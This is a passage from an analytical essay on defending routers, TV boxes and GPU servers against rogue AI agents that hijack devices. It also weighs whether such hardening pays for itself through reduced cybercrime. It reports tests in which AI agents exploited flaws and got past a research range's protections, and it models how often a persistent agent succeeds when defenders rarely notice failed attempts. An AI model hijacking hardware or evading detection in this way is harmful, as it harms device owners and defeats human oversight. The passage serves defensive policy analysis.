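When a maker publishes a fix, it usually also reveals the flaw to attackers, so owners have until the first attacks to install the update. Many owners hadn't installed the update that would have protected them from WannaCry, although it had been available for months.

The Toronto worm experiment included three extra machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues report that the agent gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The agent had public instructions for exploiting the flaws, so it didn't have to work out an attack from the fix alone. Two of the flaws help only an intruder who already has some access to the machine. The third can be exploited from outside, and the agent succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on it. The experiment shows that a model can exploit a flaw it never saw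 in training, but it doesn't measure how many days a model would need to do so after a real announcement.

To see the effect of a shorter gap, suppose a maker publishes each flaw together with its fix, and a device installs updates every 30 days. The announcement is equally likely to fall on any day of that cycle. If attacks start *g* days after the announcement, the chance that the device is still unpatched is (30 − *g*)/30, and its average exposure is (30 − *g*)²/60 days. The last column is for a device that never gets the fix and stays in use for five more years.

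| Attacks start after | Chance that a monthly-patched device is still open | Its average exposure | Exposure if never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 0 days | 1,795 days |
| 14 days | 53% | 4.3 days | 1,811 days |
| 7 days | 77% | 8.8 days | 1,818 days |
| 1 day | 97% | 14 days | 1,824 days |

Faster attacks barely affect a device that nobody patches, since it would be exposed for about five years anyway. A device patched monthly goes from complete safety to two weeks of exposure per flaw. That is far shorter than five years, but long enough for an agent that can attack every device on the first day. Such an agent would find 97% of the monthly-patched devices still vulnerable, and it could keep control of them if its software survived the update.

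This could undo hardening that seemed sufficient. In the earlier example, an agent needed 100,000 devices, and hardening had reduced the hijackable pool from 2 million to that number. Suppose the 1.9 million hardened devices update monthly, and somebody publishes a flaw that affects a tenth of them. If attacks start a day later, about 184,000 devices will not have updated yet and will be hijackable again. Together with the 100,000 that were already hijackable, that gives the agent nearly three times as many devices as it needs until the updates arrive.

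The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. Few households will do that by hand, so only automatic updates could bring their devices close to that speed. Even automatic updates wouldn't help against a flaw that the agent discovered by itself, because no fix would exist until someone else noticed the flaw.

Patching also does not fix misconfigurations or weak passwords. The Toronto worm's average success rate per machine was 55% for those weaknesses and 52% for published software flaws.

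### What defenders can do with the same tools

Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws. AISI spent two weeks using several of these models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Router makers could do the same before release, as Buterin expects, and they would have the advantage of knowing how the software was meant to work.

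Models seem worse at watching a network for intruders. SecurityBrief US reports that in a benchmark from Simbian, which sells AI security tools, current models were far from able to work as defenders without human help.

Wider use of automated flaw-finding could make old devices easier to hijack. Router models often share code, so a flaw that a maker finds and fixes in a supported model may also exist in one it abandoned years ago. Attackers could then use the published fix to work out how to get into the old model.

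Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is supposed to use, which removes a class of mistakes that attackers exploit. But a Rust program can still accept a weak password such as "admin", and developers have to rewrite existing code to get the protection.

Formal verification goes further. Developers specify precisely what a program must do, then write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. A small program checks each step of the proof, so an AI can draft it without anyone having to trust the AI. Formal verification used to take experts so long that few products were verified this way.

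Buterin argued in May 2026 that AI would change this, in response to people who believed that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes his proposal for a small, highly secure core, with less important software kept in sandboxes that restrict what it can affect. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case, citing recent successes in which AI systems solved mathematical problems and turned existing proofs into a form that computers can check. Galois works on formal verification, so it has an interest in the answer, and proving theorems is quite different from proving that a $40 TV box is secure.

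Inabinet's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* lists Buterin's caveats about relying on proof, which include missed assumptions and flaws in hardware or neighbouring systems. For example, a proof that a router accepts only the correct password does little to protect it if every unit has the same password.

Isolation is the least ambitious of these defences and the only one that doesn't need the manufacturer's help. An owner can put a camera on a separate home network, and an internet provider can block connections from outside, as one did for apartment routers in Japan. One wrong setting can remove the protection, as happened when AISI made a mistake in Zero Energy.

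| Defence | New router from an established maker | Old router without updates | No-name TV box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flaw-finding and patching | Yes, if updates install themselves | No | Rarely |
| Memory-safe code | Yes, in new designs | No | Unlikely |
| Formal verification | Perhaps for the most important parts | No | No |
| Isolation | Yes | Yes, if the owner or provider sets it up | Yes, but it can still be an exit node if proxy software came installed |

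All four could apply to GPU servers. These servers run widely used software that many people have a reason to check, they can accept updates, and their hosts can put them behind a firewall.

### Whether ordinary hardening loses its value

The pessimistic view is that fixing known weaknesses delays attackers only briefly. Zero Energy supports this view. The range's protections stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in every attempt, but a model OpenAI released a few months later always got through. An owner who pays for hardening in 2026 may be protecting against agents that criminals will have replaced by 2028.

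Optimists reply that hardening matters more as attacks become easier, because a weakness that went unnoticed for years can now attract an attacker within minutes. Weak agents will also remain common. A rogue agent with no money has to run whatever model fits on the hardware it can get, and the most common reason the Toronto worm's model failed was that it wrote faulty attack code. A strong agent may eventually break into a hardened device, but it needs more attempts, and each failure might alert somebody.

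How much that last point matters depends on whether defenders notice failed attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, and defenders notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the agent out permanently. An agent that keeps trying will eventually get in with probability *a*/(*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*).

| Success per attempt | Nobody watching | 1% of failures noticed | 10% of failures noticed |
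|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

The 44% is the Toronto worm's success rate. The other rates are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since an agent learns from its failures and some devices may have no weakness it can find. Still, the table shows why the optimists are more likely to be right about servers than about routers. Hardening and detection strengthen each other on a network with even modest monitoring, but on a home router that nobody monitors, hardening only delays a persistent agent unless it makes the attack impossible or too resource-intensive.

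The cost of an attack probably won't protect a GPU server. Renting eight H100s costs about $27 an hour at the median price in late 2026. An agent that spent $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, to hijack such a server would recover the money in a little over six hours. Attacking a real server could cost much more, but its computing power would still be worth thousands of dollars a month.

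In the formula for an agent's losses, *k* is the share of hardened machines that keep the agent out. Today *k* is probably high for an agent running a small open-weight model, but it could become low for unmonitored devices once open models match Astra. For servers, *k* will depend on whether hosting companies respond to alerts, which none of these tests has measured.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

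The most useful experiment would run successive models against two copies of the same network, one hardened and one not, with a security team responding to alerts in both. Ordinary hardening is losing its value if the models' success rates on the two copies converge as models improve, and gaining value if the team usually stops strong agents on the hardened copy before they reach their goal. AISI plans to do part of this. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of AISI's Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and will start some models outside the network and others inside. AISI has also said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

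For household devices, researchers could compare the monthly compromise rates of patched and unpatched units of the same router model. Suppose unpatched units are 20 times as likely to be under an intruder's control this year. If the ratio later falls to two because intruders are taking over more patched units, the pessimists are right about routers.

It would also help to know whether repeated searching and fixing eventually leaves few flaws to find. A device maker could use each new AI model to search the same firmware, then fix the flaws and publish how many were found. If the counts fell towards zero even as the models improved, there would be much stronger evidence for Buterin's expectation that defenders will eventually win, at least for devices that still receive the fixes.

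## The case from present-day cybercrime

Hardening might be worth paying for even if it does little about rogue agents, because criminals already make money from hijacked devices. This argument is fairly strong for exposed GPU clusters and for routers that an internet provider can fix remotely, but doubtful for a programme that replaces every old router. Also, the largest recorded loss came through computers that ordinary updates would not have protected.

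### What counts as no-regret

Climate economists have debated no-regret policies since the 1990s. *No Regrets Options*, part of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, defines them as emission cuts with negative net costs, meaning that their benefits exceed their costs. The calculation should in principle include effects on everyone, but by convention it leaves out the benefit of avoided climate damage. The equivalent calculation for hardening would count every saving from reduced crime and every cost to anyone, but not any reduction in AI risk.

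Under the World Bank's definition, quoted in IUCN (2022), a no-regret measure "would be justified under all plausible future scenarios", including one without man-made climate change. A hardening measure therefore qualifies only if its benefit, not counting any effect on rogue agents, exceeds its cost in every plausible scenario.

A cheap measure can fail this test. A $1 warning sticker that nobody reads wastes $1 in every scenario. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* uses a separate term, low-regret, for measures with relatively low costs. A measure that saves $3 million in nine plausible futures and loses $1 million in a tenth also fails, even though it may be an excellent bet, because somebody could regret it in the tenth.

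The argument for hardening as a no-regret measure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hijacked devices cause large losses now.
2. Hardening would avert enough of those losses to cover its cost.
3. So hardening is justified whatever one believes about rogue agents.

Even if both premises are true today, the conclusion may not hold "whatever one believes" about AI. Beliefs about AI affect how long one should expect the benefits to last, even when reducing AI risk isn't counted among them. Suppose a $100 router would normally protect its owner for five years, at $20 a year. Someone who expects criminals to have agents that can break into it by 2028 should count on only two years of protection, at $50 a year.

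### Losses tied to hijacked devices

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses from just over a million complaints about internet crime. About 85% of those losses came from fraud in which criminals mostly trick people into handing over money, so securing the world's routers would barely reduce them.

| Category | Reported loss in 2025 | Connection to hijacked devices |
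|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | Little, since victims send the money themselves |
| Data breach | $435 million | Some intrusions pass through hijacked devices, but there is no breakdown |
| Account takeover | $360 million | Some, but the FBI's warning is about criminals who pose as bank support staff |
| Ransomware | $32 million | As for data breaches |
| Botnet | $13.9 million | Direct |

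The botnet category had 715 complaints and less than 0.1% of the losses. These figures must greatly understate what criminals do with hijacked devices, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a thief empties a bank account through somebody's hijacked router, the loss will probably be recorded under another type. The ransomware figure also leaves out lost business, wages and repairs.

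Criminal cases give a better idea of the losses, although prosecutors have an incentive to choose large figures. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that the four botnets disrupted in March 2026 had issued more than 316,000 commands to flood targets with traffic. Some victims reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repairs. If one command in a hundred caused $20,000 of damage, the total would be about $63 million, or $21 for each of the three million hijacked devices. The rate of one in a hundred is a guess. Many commands probably did no lasting harm, and several may have been part of the same attack.

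SocksEscort, which sold access to hijacked routers, is the most useful case for judging router replacement. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* puts the losses in the millions, while TechNadu's *SocksEscort Cybercrime Proxy Network Taken Down in Operation Lightning* reports that investigators attribute tens of millions in losses worldwide to the service. One customer of a cryptocurrency exchange lost $1 million, according to Hackread's *Feds Dismantle SocksEscort Proxy Network Used in Global Fraud*. SocksEscort's own customers paid it about $5.8 million, according to CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort*, and presumably expected to steal more than that.

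A much larger loss came through 911 S5, a proxy botnet that the FBI dismantled in 2024. The U.S. Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from the botnet's addresses, with a confirmed loss of more than $5.9 billion. The botnet ran on Windows computers rather than routers. Their owners had installed free VPN programs or pirated software containing the malware, so security updates would not have kept it out.

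The $5.9 billion also overstates how much fraud the hijacked computers caused. It counts all the fraud that passed through them, and some of the fraudsters would have rented addresses elsewhere if 911 S5 hadn't existed.

There is no good dollar figure for advertising fraud. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) describes boxes that play video ads in a window the owner never sees. At its peak, the operation produced about 40 billion requests a day for advertisers to bid on, more than 4% of the connected-TV traffic that the security company HUMAN observed. Most such requests don't lead to a sale. At that peak rate and a price of $20 per thousand ads, advertisers would lose about $29 million a year if one request in 10,000 led to a paid ad, or $290 million if one in 1,000 did.

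Peer-reviewed estimates of average losses are modest. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) estimates that crimes that exist only because of computers cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year. Payment fraud and similar offences cost tens of dollars, and tax and welfare fraud, much of which has moved online, costs the low hundreds. Botnets can contribute to all of these, as 911 S5 did to welfare fraud, but the study doesn't estimate their share. It also predates the pandemic claims and the largest TV-box botnets.

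The first premise is therefore true. Losses through hijacked devices plausibly reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and more in a bad year. But they are a small part of cybercrime losses, and nobody knows how much of the total passes through devices their owners could have patched.

### Replacing old routers

Let *N* be the number of routers, *c* the yearly cost of replacing one, *L* the yearly losses through those routers, and *e* the share of the losses that replacement averts. The programme breaks even when

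*e* × *L* = *N* × *c*.

If there are a million unsupported routers, which is close to one of the published counts of neglected devices, and each replacement costs $20 a year, the programme would cost $20 million a year. If SocksEscort caused $50 million of losses between the summer of 2020 and March 2026, the losses averaged about $8.8 million a year.

Nobody has measured *e*. The closest evidence is the share of devices that earlier programmes fixed or cleaned. Results range from an extra 18 percentage points from quarantine in the Mirai trial to reductions of 67–97% from company repairs in Japan.

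| Share of losses averted | Saving if SocksEscort were the only loss | Yearly losses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | $1.6 million | $111 million |
| 67% | $5.9 million | $30 million |
| 97% | $8.5 million | $21 million |

Replacing old routers would pay for itself only if all the crime routed through them cost between two and 13 times as much as the losses linked to SocksEscort. Two or three times seems quite possible, because SocksEscort had competitors and criminals also use routers to flood websites with traffic, but 13 times is harder to believe. The number of routers matters just as much. With the 12.7 million vulnerable devices in the largest published count, the programme would cost $254 million a year, and losses would have to be 30 times SocksEscort's even at the best success rate.

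The calculation is very different for routers that criminals are already using. If SocksEscort usually had about 8,000 infected routers, as it did shortly before it closed, each one accounted for about $1,100 of losses a year, and a $100 replacement would pay for itself in 33 days. If it usually had three times as many, that would take about 100 days. But the saving lasts only until the operators hijack another old router, which might take minutes. Replacing infected routers would work better if the police closed the service at the same time.

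Cheaper forms of hardening are much more likely to pay for themselves. A Japanese internet provider blocked outside access to its customers' routers, at an undisclosed cost. If a provider could do this for $1 per router, protecting a million routers would have a one-time cost of $1 million. Averting 67% of SocksEscort's losses would recover that in about two months, or in less than two years if nine-tenths of the averted crime moved elsewhere.

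None of this helps with TV boxes that criminals infected before sale. Some no-name boxes won't show pirated films and sport without proxy software, according to KrebsOnSecurity, so an owner who switches to a clean box has to buy the new one and also loses the free channels. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the malware in one botnet also turned up in telehealth equipment and digital signs, and a clinic can't simply unplug a device its patients depend on.

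### Securing exposed servers

Servers are cheaper to protect relative to the value of what intruders can take from them. Suppose that 10,000 real Ray clusters are open to the internet, the middle guess in the earlier estimate, and that a fifth of them have four suitable GPUs each. Finding and warning an operator costs $50, and adding a login or firewall rule takes $500 of staff time. At $1.60 per GPU-hour, the November median for a group that includes many older data-centre GPUs, an intruder who took every suitable GPU would steal an average of about $31 of computing time per cluster each day.

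The low success rate in the table is the highest rate at which vulnerable Ollama addresses moved to a fixed version without prompting. The middle rate is the increase due to warnings in the German trial, and the high rate is the first reduction from blocking in Japan.

| Share of clusters secured | Total cost | Hijacking averted per secured cluster to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $650,000 | 71 days |
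| 45% | $2.75 million | 20 days |
| 90% | $5 million | 18 days |

The response rate matters little above 45%, because most of the money goes on repairs, and repairs that don't happen cost nothing.

The last column is an average over all clusters, including those no intruder would have touched. If intruders would have taken one cluster in ten, each hijacking in the middle row would need to last 200 days. That length is plausible, because the second ShadowRay campaign may have run for 14 months before researchers discovered it, although few of its victims can have lost every GPU for the whole time. The rental price overstates the loss when a GPU would otherwise have sat idle, since its owner loses little more than electricity. But the calculation leaves out stolen data and models, which for some companies would be worth far more than the computing time.

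A similar programme for Ollama servers would be harder to justify. Few of them are likely to have a suitable GPU, and most are exposed only briefly, so the programme might pay $500 to secure a machine that its owner was about to switch off.

### Who pays, and what else the money could buy

The owner of a hijacked device usually loses very little. In a Berkeley study described by KrebsOnSecurity (2018), one large attack by 24,000 devices cost their owners $323,974 in bandwidth and electricity, or $13.50 each. Most of that was bandwidth (The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018)), which a household on an unlimited plan wouldn't notice. An owner who spent $100 on a new router to avoid a $13.50 loss would be worse off, even if the router saved a stranger $1,000.

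This mismatch between who pays and who benefits explains why people leave such measures undone. It doesn't refute the no-regret claim, which counts everyone's costs and benefits together. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the same explanation for unused no-regret options in climate policy, where markets don't reward people for the benefits they create. A subsidy would move the cost from the owner to taxpayers, who are closer to being the people who benefit. Making poorer households pay would be especially hard to defend if they are more likely to keep an old router because they can't afford another.

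Throwing away working routers also harms the environment, and the no-regret test must include that harm. If the harm from early disposal and manufacture added $10 to each $100 replacement, the break-even losses would rise by a tenth. That increase wouldn't settle whether to replace routers, but it is a reason to prefer blocking outside access or switching off remote administration where those are enough.

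Locked firmware could do more lasting damage. A maker can protect a router by letting it run only software the maker has approved. This stops intruders from installing altered firmware, but it also stops owners from installing independent software such as OpenWrt, which can keep some routers secure after the maker stops supporting them. A rule that encouraged locking could therefore shorten the useful lives of the devices it was meant to protect. It could also easily fail a broader no-regret standard that the IPCC mentions, under which a policy must not rule out better options later. Requiring makers to unlock routers when support ends would avoid much of the problem.

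Criminals will also adapt to hardening. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that only 9% of the Aisuru botnet's known control servers stayed active after the March 2026 takedown, but that the reported infrastructure then grew to more than twice its pre-takedown size. Hardening might do better than a takedown, but if half the crime prevented on replaced routers moved to other devices, every break-even figure for router replacement would double.

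A no-regret measure only has to be better than doing nothing, so the best objection is that the money might do more good elsewhere. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* concludes that it would be rational to spend less on anticipating cybercrime, through products such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on responding to it. Citizens pay tens of dollars a year for such products, and the police are particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals.

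A case in the 911 S5 investigation supports this. Fraudsters used hijacked IP addresses and stolen cards to place about 2,525 orders, worth $5.5 million, at an online shop for American military personnel. Fraud checks and investigators stopped most of the orders even though they came from convincing household addresses, and the loss was about $254,000. Nobody had to find or repair a hijacked computer. Better checks on unemployment claims might have prevented more of the $5.9 billion loss than any plausible amount of device hardening, since fraudsters can use a new address for each claim.

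Still, each organisation has to build its own fraud checks, whereas a secured router cannot be used to attack anyone. This is a much stronger argument for securing routers if it costs $1 per router than if it costs $100.

### What the argument would justify

Even where hardening pays for itself, liability might not be the right way to bring it about, because lawsuits and insurance also cost money. The IPCC similarly notes that the existence of a no-regret option in climate policy isn't enough, because someone also has to design a policy that costs less than it saves. A provider can block outside access without a court having to divide the damage among its customers. For many cluster operators, a warning may be enough. For infected TV boxes, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests working through app stores and retailers, which could keep proxy software out of homes without lawsuits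 against residents.

The money saved by preventing cybercrime also doesn't measure how much AI risk falls. Removing every TV box that plays hidden ads might save advertisers hundreds of millions of dollars without removing a single GPU that a rogue agent could use. Securing one cluster of idle GPUs might leave such an agent with no hardware to run on, even if it saved the owner little more than the cost of electricity. A government worried about rogue agents would therefore start with the cluster, although ranking projects by the crime they prevent could reasonably put the TV boxes first.

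Some hardening will also cost more than the crime it prevents, but people who worry about AI will still support it. If replacing a million routers costs $20 million a year and prevents $8.5 million of crime, these supporters would have to argue that the reduction in AI risk is worth at least $11.5 million a year. That would require defending the premises about rogue agents that a no-regret case was supposed to make unnecessary.
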